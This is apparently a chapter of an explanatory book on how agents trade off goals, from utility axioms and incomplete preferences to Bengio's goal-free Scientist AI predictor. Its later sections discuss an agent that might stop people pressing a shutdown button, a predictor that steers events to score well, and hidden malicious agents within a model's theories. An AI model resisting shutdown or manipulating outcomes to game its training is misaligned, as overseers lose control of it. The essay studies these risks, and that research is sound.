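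### A being that already knows

Lattimore and Hutter note that if an agent knows its environment and its goal, the best policy is easy to construct, ignoring the computation required. The agent works through every possible sequence of actions and results, averages over whatever is random, and picks the best action at each step. With the slot machines, it always plays the one that pays 60%, so it has no regret. If it also knows the result of every trial in advance, it plays whichever machine is about to pay.

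The trade-off between exploring and exploiting comes from ignorance combined with irreversible time. If a player who didn't know the payout rates of two slot machines could rewind time and keep her memories, she could play each machine 10,000 times, go back to the start and choose the better one, having lost nothing. Real players can't get their trials back, even when they can recover from every mistake. Traps make the trade-off worse because a single trial can ruin all the later ones. The trade-off applies to anything that has to learn by acting, however well it reasons.

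Knowing the world doesn't remove every trade-off. The office robot knew exactly what each of its four plans would achieve, but with the doors locked it still couldn't get the best score for both the parcels and the map. To avoid that problem too, a being would need enough means as well as full knowledge.

The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that such a being wouldn't choose at all. In *Human Action*, he argued that people act only because they are dissatisfied, and that they act repeatedly only because they can't remove their dissatisfaction all at once. An almighty being could remove it all at once, so it would have nothing left to do. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, he argued that describing God as acting is anthropomorphism.

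Mises's argument is too hasty for a being that merely has enough means. The robot in the unlocked building gave nothing up, but it still chose its plan for the result it expected. The argument works better for a being whose wishes come true directly, since it has no actions to select for their results. Even that being could have conflicting wishes. If it wanted a world with no suffering and also wanted people to show courage in the face of suffering, no amount of knowledge or power would give it both.

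## Several goals in one agent

An agent whose goals conflict has to decide how much of one to give up for another. With the doors locked, the office robot could score 3 for parcels and 1 for the map, or the reverse. Its owner settled the choice by making each parcel point worth two map points.

That ratio is an exchange rate between goals. The robot uses it to settle the trade-off, but the trade-off would exist without it. Some people think any sensible agent with several goals must have such a rate, at least implicitly. Others think an agent can refuse to set one and still choose well.

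### Four axioms

The main argument for exchange rates starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about preferences between lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with some probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
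- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

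An agent satisfies all four exactly when we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

To see where the exchange rate comes from, suppose the robot can either deliver first for certain or take a gamble. The gamble gives it the ideal scores of 3 and 3 with probability p, and otherwise the idling plan's scores of 1 and 1. By continuity, the robot prefers the gamble if p is high enough and delivering first if p is low enough. By completeness, it can compare the two options at every p in between. Transitivity and independence ensure that its preference switches at a single value of p. If it switches at 2/3, delivering first has a utility of 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it switches at 1/3 when the certain option is mapping first instead, mapping first has a utility of 1/3. Two extra points for parcels are then worth twice as much as two extra points for the map, which is the owner's rate.

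Transitivity and independence alone don't produce a rate for trading one goal against another. One robot might prefer a plan only if its average scores are at least as good on both jobs and better on one. It satisfies both axioms but violates completeness, because it can't rank delivering first against mapping first. Another robot might use the map score only to break exact ties on parcels. It can rank every pair of plans but violates continuity, because it won't give up any fraction of a parcel point for any improvement in the map.

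The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom. In 1962 he described someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if those chances are swapped. This person may be unwilling to name the exact chance at which their preference changes, and Aumann saw no reason to call that irrational.

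### Trading down

We would have a reason if people with incomplete preferences ended up losing things they wanted. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way this could happen in 1997. It needs an option A, a slightly spoiled version of it called A−, and an option B that the agent can't compare with either. For a robot without an exchange rate, they might be:

| Option | Parcels | Map |
|---|---|---|
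| A: deliver first | 3 | 1 |
| A−: deliver first, with one parcel late | 2.9 | 1 |
| B: map first | 1 | 3 |

The robot starts with A, and the manager offers to swap it for B. The robot doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The manager then offers to swap B for A−. The robot doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may accept again. If it does, it ends up with A−, even though it prefers A and could have kept it. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could use such swaps to take money from the agent.

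The pump depends on a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better or worse. If the robot were indifferent between A and B instead, it would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems preferential gaps so that they will willingly shut down when someone presses a button. To avoid the money pump, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the robot refuses to trade B for A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

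For the policy never to conflict with an agent's preferences, the agent must have transitive strict preferences, know which swaps are coming, and predict its own later choices. A robot without that foresight might trade A for a sealed envelope and then have to choose between two options, one with scores of 2.9 and 1 and the other with scores of 2.8 and 1. The policy forbids both. If the robot had known what was in the envelope, it would have kept A.

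Thornley also claims that no theorem proves that an agent with incomplete preferences must throw away something it wants. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do so. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem specifies only which preferences fit a utility function, and doesn't address losses. Dutch book arguments do show how some agents can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they rule out only inconsistent beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete preferences. The money pump does involve a loss, but only if the agent doesn't follow a policy like Thornley's.

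One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a simple theorem about money pumps. If an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can return it to where it started with less money, then its preferences can't be circular. This is correct, but an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. The critic accepted that completeness was the doubtful part and said that others had already pointed this out. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should be called a "coherence theorem".

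A more substantial objection is that a robot following Thornley's policy behaves like a utility maximiser anyway. If it swaps A for B and then refuses A−, we can explain both choices by saying that B has the highest utility. But if it had never been offered A, it might choose A− over B. No utility function that ranks A above A− fits both that choice and the swap, because B would have to rank at least as high as A, and A− at least as high as B.

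### Committees that sign contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents. Each member has its own utility function and can veto any change. If one member prefers pepperoni on a pizza and another prefers mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they aren't circular. The robot without an exchange rate would have one member for parcels and one for the map.

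Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as different states, with no preference between them.

The robot's committee is safe from the money pump because the parcels member vetoes the first swap. But the veto can also make the committee miss a gain. Suppose the robot could swap A for B and then B for A+, a version of A that scores 3.1 for parcels. The parcels member still vetoes the first swap, so the robot keeps A when it could have had A+.

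Wentworth later changed his mind, and with David Lorell he argued that subagents would sign contracts to stop this from happening. In their example, the two of them share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities include:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Suppose half their pizzas arrive with mushroom and an offer to change to anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. The other half arrive with anchovy and an offer to change to pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. If both give up these vetoes, they still get anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and Lorell's rises from 2 to 2.5.

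The offers may not balance so evenly. If three-quarters of the pizzas arrive with anchovy, giving up both vetoes would lower Lorell's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by holding a lottery when they sign the contract, with only a one-in-three chance that Lorell loses his veto. They then expect to have anchovy as often as before, and again get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Lorell's average rises to 2.75, and Wentworth's from 1.25 to 1.5.

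Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind can do better by completing their preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what the completed preferences would look like. If a group's preferences satisfy the four axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights determine how much of one member's utility the group would trade for another's.

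Thornley replies that the argument assumes a short-sighted veto rule. A robot that knows it can get A+ by way of B will accept B without a contract. Wentworth answers that agents often don't know which offers will come. Thornley thinks the robot can then treat the swap as a lottery. If it thinks A+ will be available half the time, it can compare A with that lottery. If it doesn't know that A+ might be available, it may well miss out, but it won't notice and so has no reason to change its preferences.

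The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a far-sighted designer may be able to improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences. Even this depends on which offers the agent is likely to get. It might be equally likely to have the chance to trade A for B and then B for a better version of A, or to do the reverse. In that case, a fixed preference for either A or B would make it miss a gain half the time. Subagents may also fail to agree on a contract. For example, two castaways waiting for a boat with room for only one have little to offer each other for the seat.

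*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule. It proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when some results depend on chance. The proof doesn't require the agent's preferences to be transitive. The paper builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, as long as they avoid cycles that contain a strict preference.

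Some gaps in an agent's preferences can close when it discovers options it hadn't considered, because it may have to avoid choosing something worse than an option it gave up earlier. But the paper shows that if the options fall into several classes, and the agent can compare them only within a class, it will never have to rank the best option in one class against the best in another.

Wentworth objects that the rule just completes the agent's preferences at the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as if it had always preferred it. This could matter a great deal for Thornley's proposal, since an agent that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might stop people from pressing it. The paper's defence is that the agent could equally well have picked another plan, so following one doesn't reveal a preference for it. This is a good answer to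 whether an agent needs an exchange rate, because no rate determined its choice, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to shut the agent down later.

### Whether a market is one agent

Wentworth's main real-world example of a committee is a financial market. He argues that markets generally have no utility function, because the trades they accept depend on who owns what.

Suppose Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is the square of her peppers times her mushrooms, and Bob's is his peppers times the square of his mushrooms. In one market, Alice owns almost everything, with 12 tonnes of peppers and 2 of mushrooms. In another, Bob owns almost everything, with 3 tonnes of peppers and 2 of mushrooms. In both markets, the price of a tonne of mushrooms is 3 tonnes of peppers. An outsider offers 6 tonnes of peppers for 1 tonne of mushrooms. Alice accepts, because her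 utility rises from 288 to 324, but Bob refuses, because his would fall from 12 to 9. Someone who could see only the prices would think that the same offer had been both accepted and refused in the same market.

One reply is that the market's options should be described by how much of each good Alice and Bob each have, not by the totals, and that its preferences might then be consistent. But vetoes can still cause trouble. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would lose nothing, and she could give him one of the peppers.

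People who think capable agents combine into one agent expect Alice and Bob to find a way to do so. Even if they couldn't trade afterwards, they could agree in advance to accept an offer that might favour either of them. For example, if a coin flip decided which of them won a million dollars and which lost a dollar, both would gain on average.

Such agreements require Alice and Bob to have compatible ideas of a fair deal, because their utilities have no common scale. Defenders of the single-agent view accept this, and also that existing markets miss many gains of this kind. A market will behave more like one agent if its traders are better at bargaining, but nothing guarantees that they will be good at it.

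### Keeping what you have

Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, explains how one person can be in a similar position to a committee. They may find several utility functions reasonable and be unable to choose between them. Suppose the robot's owner isn't sure whether a parcel point is worth half a map point or two map points. If she makes a change only when both views favour it, she has a range of exchange rates instead of a single one. She will give up a parcel point only for more than two map points, and a map point only for more than two parcel points.

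In the *Introduction* to the same book, *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that this is common. He imagines a couple choosing a film, where each claims to be indifferent and asks the other to decide. In standard economic models, exact indifference should be very rare. Mandler thinks such people are more often unable to rank the films.

Incomparability would also explain why people tend to keep what they have, which economists often treat as a mistake. Refusing to swap options they can't rank protects them from the money pump, which they might fall into if they accepted. People may therefore demand a lot to give up a good, and offer little to get more of it, out of caution about a comparison they can't make, even if they don't dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

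Mandler's argument shows that keeping what you have prevents losses, but not that this is always the best rule, since the committee that stuck to A missed the chance of A+. A band also gives less guidance than a rate. If citizens have wide bands for the value of clean air, many different levels of pollution may pass a government's cost-benefit test.

### Absolute priority

Another way to avoid an exchange rate is to put one goal above all others. Suppose the robot's owner says that avoiding injury always comes first, and parcels matter only when two plans are equally safe. Mandler calls this a "decided trade-off", because the owner's rule settles that the robot won't give up any safety for parcels.

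Absolute priority violates continuity. Delivering twenty parcels safely is better than staying put, and staying put is better than injuring someone. Continuity requires some gamble between delivering the parcels safely and injuring someone to be better than staying put. But any such gamble carries some risk of injury, so the robot prefers to stay put even if the risk is one in a billion.

Almost everything a robot does changes the probability of an injury. One corridor may be slightly safer than another, and waiting a minute may be safer than either. Exact ties in safety are therefore rare, so the goal of delivering parcels has almost no influence. If standing still is even slightly safer than moving, the robot will never deliver anything. Mandler similarly argues that if all consumers gave one good absolute priority over another, firms would stop producing the less important good.

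The owner could tell the robot to ignore any risk of injury below one in a million. But if it runs a million errands, each with an independent risk of one in two million, the chance of at least one injury is 39%. She could limit the total risk instead. The robot would then deliver the most parcels by starting with the errands that deliver the most per unit of risk and continuing until it reached the limit. If the last errand it accepts delivers five parcels per unit of risk, that is in effect its exchange rate between parcels and risk at that limit. The owner didn't choose this rate directly, but changing the limit would change it.

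### Good enough

An agent can also look for an option that is good enough on every goal, which is called satisficing. If the robot's owner asks for at least 2 points on each job, the robot can alternate between the jobs and doesn't need an exchange rate. As with a single satiable goal, this works only if the agent has the means to reach the standard. If the owner asked for 3 points for parcels and 2 for the map, no plan behind the locked doors would be good enough.

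Choosing the standards can also settle the trade-off in advance. By asking for 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, the owner has decided to give up some parcels for a better map. If a plan scoring 2 and 2.5 becomes available, a robot that only has to meet the standards may still choose 2 and 2. To rule that out, it needs a further rule against choosing dominated plans, although that rule doesn't require an exchange rate.

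Uncertainty makes satisficing harder, because the robot may have to trade the chance of meeting one standard against the chance of meeting another. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of meeting the standard for parcels and an 80% chance of meeting the standard for the map, while another has chances of 90% and 95%. If only meeting both standards counts, and the two chances are independent, the first plan succeeds 79% of the time and the second 86%, so the second is better. But a robot that maximises this probability is maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so it has complete preferences again.

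### One number for several goals

Designers often express a program's goals as a single number, called a reward. Researchers disagree about whether one number can express several goals, or whether some programs should receive a separate number for each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the common assumption that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. It lists Vamplew and colleagues (2022) among those who have debated whether such assumptions are justified.

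The case for a single number is strongest when the designer has settled on preferences that satisfy the four axioms, because some utility function always fits them. But that function may not be a weighted sum of the goals. Suppose the robot loses time whenever it changes jobs, so that alternating scores only 1.9 on each goal. The scores for delivering first and mapping first average 2 on each goal, so at least one of those plans beats alternating whatever weights the owner uses. If she wants a balanced result, she can reward the robot for the lower of its two scores. Alternating then earns 1.9, and the other two plans earn 1 each.

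This reward is still one number, but it is harder to assign during the morning. Delivering another parcel adds no reward if the mapping is already behind, so the reward for a delivery depends on what the robot has done so far. A program that sees only the robot's current position lacks the information to predict the reward.

A single number can't express a preferential gap, because the number for delivering first has to be higher than, lower than, or the same as the number for mapping first. Two separate scores leave the ranking open and let the owner change her mind about the weights later. But something still has to choose a plan, and the two scores alone don't determine which one.

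### What it costs to refuse

An agent can therefore refuse to set an exchange rate between its goals without becoming easy to exploit, as long as it remembers what it has given up or sticks to what it has. It still faces the trade-off between those goals whichever method it uses.

Gambles create a further difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds A and which holds B. The owner then adds 0.1 to the parcel score of whatever is in the left envelope. The left envelope now gives equal chances of an improved A and an improved B, while the right gives equal chances of A and B, so the left seems better. Yet however the coin landed, the robot can't rank the contents of the two envelopes, because it would be comparing an improved A with B or an improved B with A.

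Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* examines two principles that conflict in such cases. Under Stochastic Dominance, the robot must prefer the left envelope, because it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, it need not, because the right envelope is guaranteed not to give a worse outcome than the left. Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance. If they are right, the robot must prefer the left envelope even though it knows that it would have no preference after opening both. The two principles never conflict for an agent with complete preferences.

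Refusing to set a single rate also makes it harder to make decisions one at a time. Suppose the owner with a band of rates has robots in two buildings. In one, she can give up 1 parcel point for 1.8 map points, and in the other, she can give up 1 map point for 1.8 parcel points. If she judges each offer separately and accepts only clear improvements, she refuses both, even though accepting both would have gained her 0.8 points of each kind.

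With any fixed exchange rate, she would have accepted at least one of the offers, because a parcel point and a map point can't each be worth at least 1.8 of the other. She could have judged each offer separately and never missed a gain on both goals. Without a rate, she has to compare combinations of offers. Two offers make four combinations, and twenty make more than a million.

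## Predictors and services designed to have no goals

An agent that refuses to decide how much of one goal to give up for another still has goals. Some researchers have proposed systems that would be highly capable but pursue no goals of their own, so they would have none to trade off.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which takes a starting point and a destination and returns a route. The program may compare thousands of routes, but it does nothing to make the driver follow the best one.

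The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services" instead of a single mind. Each service performs a limited task, such as designing a part, with a fixed amount of resources. Some services develop new services. A service may plan how to do its task, but none needs a lasting goal for the world as a whole.

In 2022 a writer using the name Janus described language models as simulators. A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives probabilities for what comes next. By sampling from these repeatedly, it can write speeches for a character who wants to conquer the world. In Janus's view, that goal belongs to the character, not the model.

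A program that learns from examples might still acquire goals nobody intended. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a project to rule this out for one kind of system, which he calls Scientist AI.

### Three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

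They claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. This doesn't imply that the system wants nothing. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can't hurt anyone but may want a great deal.

Weakening a pillar is also less reliable than removing it. A system that can only print answers has few affordances, but people act on its answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that even a program on an isolated computer can influence its operators. They therefore address both affordances and goals. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but could only output probabilities, and its training should leave it without goals.

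By their quite strict definition, a program that learns to sort pictures into categories by likelihood has no goal, but it gains one if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another.

### From theories to probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that explain the data, and the inference machine uses them to answer questions.

Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this week. One theory is that the bank is sound but the subject of rumours, and another is that it is insolvent. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. As with AIXI, shorter theories have higher priors, so if the two fit the data equally well but take 20 and 21 bits, the first counts twice as much and their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the bank has a 15% chance of failing on the first theory and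 60% on the second, the answer is

2/3 × 15% + 1/3 × 60% = 30%

Both theories fit equally well, so ordinary training might have produced a model that used only the first and gave an answer of 15%. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence dangerous in itself, because the discarded theory may be the one that predicts harm.

Nobody can list every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average. It can train on imaginary cases generated by the world model, much as AlphaGo improved by playing games generated from the rules of go. More computing power should bring it closer to the correct average, though it may still miss a good theory altogether. The search has been compared to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

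The correct average is a single number, so the system cannot choose among correct answers based on their effects. If a question has an impossible premise, however, the average is zero divided by zero. Any number would then fit, so the system should refuse to give one. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

People's statements need special treatment, because a system that learns to continue them may also learn to imitate the goals behind them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose recording most text as an act of communication. If a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent, the data record only that the newspaper reported this on a certain date. Whether the bank is insolvent becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. If true,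 that statement would help explain the newspaper report, the bank's accounts and a director's resignation all at once. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour theories about the bank over theories about what people tend to write. They specify what this conversion of the data must achieve but don't provide a program that does it.

### Indifference to consequences

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. They express this as a symmetry. A shuffle, σ, rearranges the possible worlds in a way that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question about y given x,

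Q(y, given x) = Q(σy, given σx)

In their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and a published forecast affects which way it goes. If the forecast gives a chance of between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance, so any forecast in this range is correct once published. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 with correct forecasts, by giving a 75% chance of going up whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

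One shuffle swaps up and down, both for the number and for the forecasts. It turns each possible history into a mirror image with the same prior probability, if all forecasts were equally likely to begin with. An invariant predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of going up from 5 must therefore forecast a 75% chance of going down from −5. The steering predictor forecasts a 75% chance of going up from both, so it isn't invariant. But a predictor that always pushes the number back towards 0 passes this test, because 0 is its own mirror image.

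The exact Bayesian average is always invariant. It is the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. A shuffle changes neither the data nor any prior probability, so the ratio stays the same. A program that gives every question the same answer is also invariant, so passing the test doesn't show that a predictor is accurate.

A half-trained predictor will almost certainly fail the test, because its mistakes won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike.

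To achieve this, the designers fix the data before training begins and score the predictor only on its distance from the Bayesian average. The predictor can learn to predict harm, but the designers can't reward it for preventing harm or for any other result of its answers, nor can they keep one version because its forecasts turned out better in use. What happens after a forecast can enter the data for a later training run, but only as further evidence to explain.

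They argue that any training objective that rewards consequences would break the symmetry. They haven't yet worked out exactly how these practical rules relate to the formal definition, and they accept that it is hard to check from the outside whether a training process is invariant.

### How likely a dangerous predictor is

These rules remove one reason for training to produce a predictor that steers events, but it might still produce one by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. Its designers first name a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with a safety check, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed amount compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

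probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. By definition, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the dangerous share of all the groups combined is also at most C × R. This bound is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

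They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor acts as a safety check on a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

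They don't claim that the mistakes are independent, and in a neural network the mistakes might well not be. A predictor that rated one kind of flattery as harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that single error. They answer that such a systematic error should conflict with the rest of what the predictor has learned, for example about paraphrases and contradictions. That seems plausible, but only experiments could show how often it happens.

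The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could only favour them by coincidence. Researchers can look for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't prove it is small.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. The full safety argument depends on two assumptions: that nobody has rigged the data or the prior, and that the exact Bayesian average would be safe to use. The second assumption could fail if many answers each added a small risk and these added up to a large one.

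### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

The scaffold, which is ordinary program code separate from the predictor, chooses the questions, calls other tools and releases the answers. It includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the log-odds of the harmful event compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, increases the log-odds by 0.70. The guardrail therefore takes consequences into account, but under rules that people can read and check. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor and scaffold together may be an agent, as the office robot was when it used the door program.

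This division of labour matters most when a forecast affects the event it is about. The bank had a 30% chance of failing, but that assumed nobody published a forecast. Suppose depositors would react like this:

| Published forecast of failure | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Under 20% | 5% |
| 20% or more | 99% |

When a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail, the forecast can change that chance. A low forecast reassures people, while a high one starts a run on the bank. Forecasts of 5% and 99% could both be correct, because publishing either one would make the actual chance match it, so requiring a correct forecast doesn't determine which one the predictor should give.

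Rewarding accuracy after the event would make things worse. One common rule penalises a forecast by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecast probability is correct, the average penalty is 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20 for a forecast of 5%, and 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.06 for a forecast of 99%. Training on this penalty would favour a predictor that starts the run, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, which is one reason for the ban on rewarding consequences.

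Even without such a reward, the system has to give some answer. The 2025 proposal was to ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast. That question has one answer, 30%, which a regulator could use privately. But publishing it would start the run and make the figure wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggested asking a second copy of the system whether revealing an answer would do harm.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking about each possible forecast separately. The scaffold looks for a figure q such that

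q = Q(the bank fails, given that the scaffold publishes q)

The predictor reports a 5% chance of failure for any q under 20% and a 99% chance for any q of 20% or more. The question has one correct answer for each value of q, so the predictor makes no choice. The scaffold finds that 5% and 99% both satisfy the equation and picks between them by an explicit rule, such as taking the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The guardrail would block 99% anyway, because that forecast raises the log-odds of failure by 5.4 compared with silence.

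So the system forecasts 5% because people wrote a rule that favors it. Symmetry couldn't have determined which forecast to choose, since a 5% chance of failure isn't the mirror image of a 1% chance of survival. By applying the rule, the scaffold selects a forecast based on its consequences, as an agent would. Somebody still has to make the choice, though moving it out of the predictor makes it visible.

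The rule could also be a bad one. If the bank is insolvent, a reassuring forecast may only delay its failure while more people deposit their savings. A rule based only on failures this week would miss that harm. Bengio and colleagues treat which harms to avoid as a moral question for people to answer, and they don't claim to have solved it.

Some situations have no consistent forecast. Suppose any forecast of 20% or more led the government to rescue the bank, cutting the chance of failure to 1%, while any lower forecast left it at 40%. Whatever the scaffold published would be wrong. The designers would let it publish the forecast closest to the resulting chance of failure, which here is 20%, although the bank would then have only a 1% chance of failing.

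The scaffold also depends on the predictor being right about how people will react. In the original case, if the predictor wrongly predicted that a reassuring forecast would leave the chance of failure at 50%, the only consistent forecast left would be 99%. The guardrail would block that forecast, so the scaffold would publish nothing and the bank would face a 30% chance of failing instead of 5%. The theorem doesn't rule out such an isolated mistake.

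### Agents inside the theories

Any good theory of a bank run includes agents, the depositors who want their money back, but a predictor can model them without sharing their goals. A theory with hidden goals of its own is more worrying. It might explain all the data so far, perhaps as the work of an unseen agent, and then produce misleading forecasts when accuracy matters most. Bengio and colleagues trace this worry to the researcher Paul Christiano, who described it in 2016.

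They give two reasons to expect such theories to carry little weight. Describing the agent takes extra bits, and just ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Working out the agent's plans also takes computing power, which leaves less for predicting the data. They add that the threat needs more research.

The argument that an agent takes extra bits to describe is strong against a theory that only adds an agent to an honest theory. It is weaker when the agent helps explain the data, because the bits that describe the agent may then replace others. Past data also can't rule out such a theory if it agrees with the honest one about everything that has happened so far.

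In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that a predictor can give weight to a theory about a malicious agent without becoming one. If the evidence supported the theory, the theory would appear in the predictor's explanations for its answers and raise the estimated chance of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This doesn't cover a process hidden in the network's weights that produces harmless explanations and false estimates. For that case, they rely on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

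### Intelligence research without agents

Bengio's project needs the concept of an agent to define what the predictor must not be. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, question whether research on intelligence needs the concept. They object that definitions of "agent" conflict, are hard to test, and in many cases borrow from human psychology. A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and in their view calling some of those numbers "beliefs" or "goals" adds nothing to the mathematics and may lead engineers to look for the wrong things.

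They reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only living things. In their view, most of what companies sell as "agentic AI" gives the impression of agency without having it.

Some researchers would rather study how a whole system models its surroundings and interacts with them. Ants in a colony follow simple local rules, yet together they solve problems that none could solve alone. Engineers have built small clusters of living cells, called xenobots, that can move and repair themselves. Researchers are also developing materials with sensing and memory spread throughout and no central controller.

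These examples show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a central planner, but not that it can occur without goals. Individual ants arguably have goals, and a colony might count as an agent on some of the tests described earlier. A system that can be described as arrays of numbers might also be described in terms of goals, as the example of AlphaGo's policy network showed.

Gardner and Baulin themselves ask whether their alternative is really different from a large group of agents, and they warn that systems without clear roles may be harder to explain and control. They also advise against abandoning agent-based designs before anyone has thoroughly tested a replacement. Their case is best read as advice about where to look for new kinds of intelligence, since a machine could still have a goal even if its engineer never described it that way.

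### The trade-offs that remain

A predictor without goals still has to trade speed against accuracy. In the 2026 design, it can answer directly from its neural network or first average over several sets of possible explanations. Limited computing power also affects which theories are worth using. The equations of quantum physics are more exact than the approximations of chemistry, but solving them for a large molecule takes so much calculation that the approximations predict better in practice.

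The training score is a weighted average over many questions, so a network of limited size may get better at one kind of question by getting worse at another. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight for questions about safety. The designers choose that minimum and the guardrail's threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmful answers but also more of the useful ones.

Someone also has to decide what to find out first. Bengio and colleagues suggest ranking experiments by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. For the bank, a full audit that settled whether it was insolvent would provide 0.92 bits of information, while a quick look at the accounts that gave the right answer 80% of the time would provide 0.25 bits.

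The audit is better by that measure, but it might take a month, while the quick look might take a day. The predictor can estimate how likely the bank is to fail in the meantime, but it has no preference about when the answer arrives. The depositors or the regulator therefore have to decide how much information is worth a month's delay.

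## How systems without goals turn into agents

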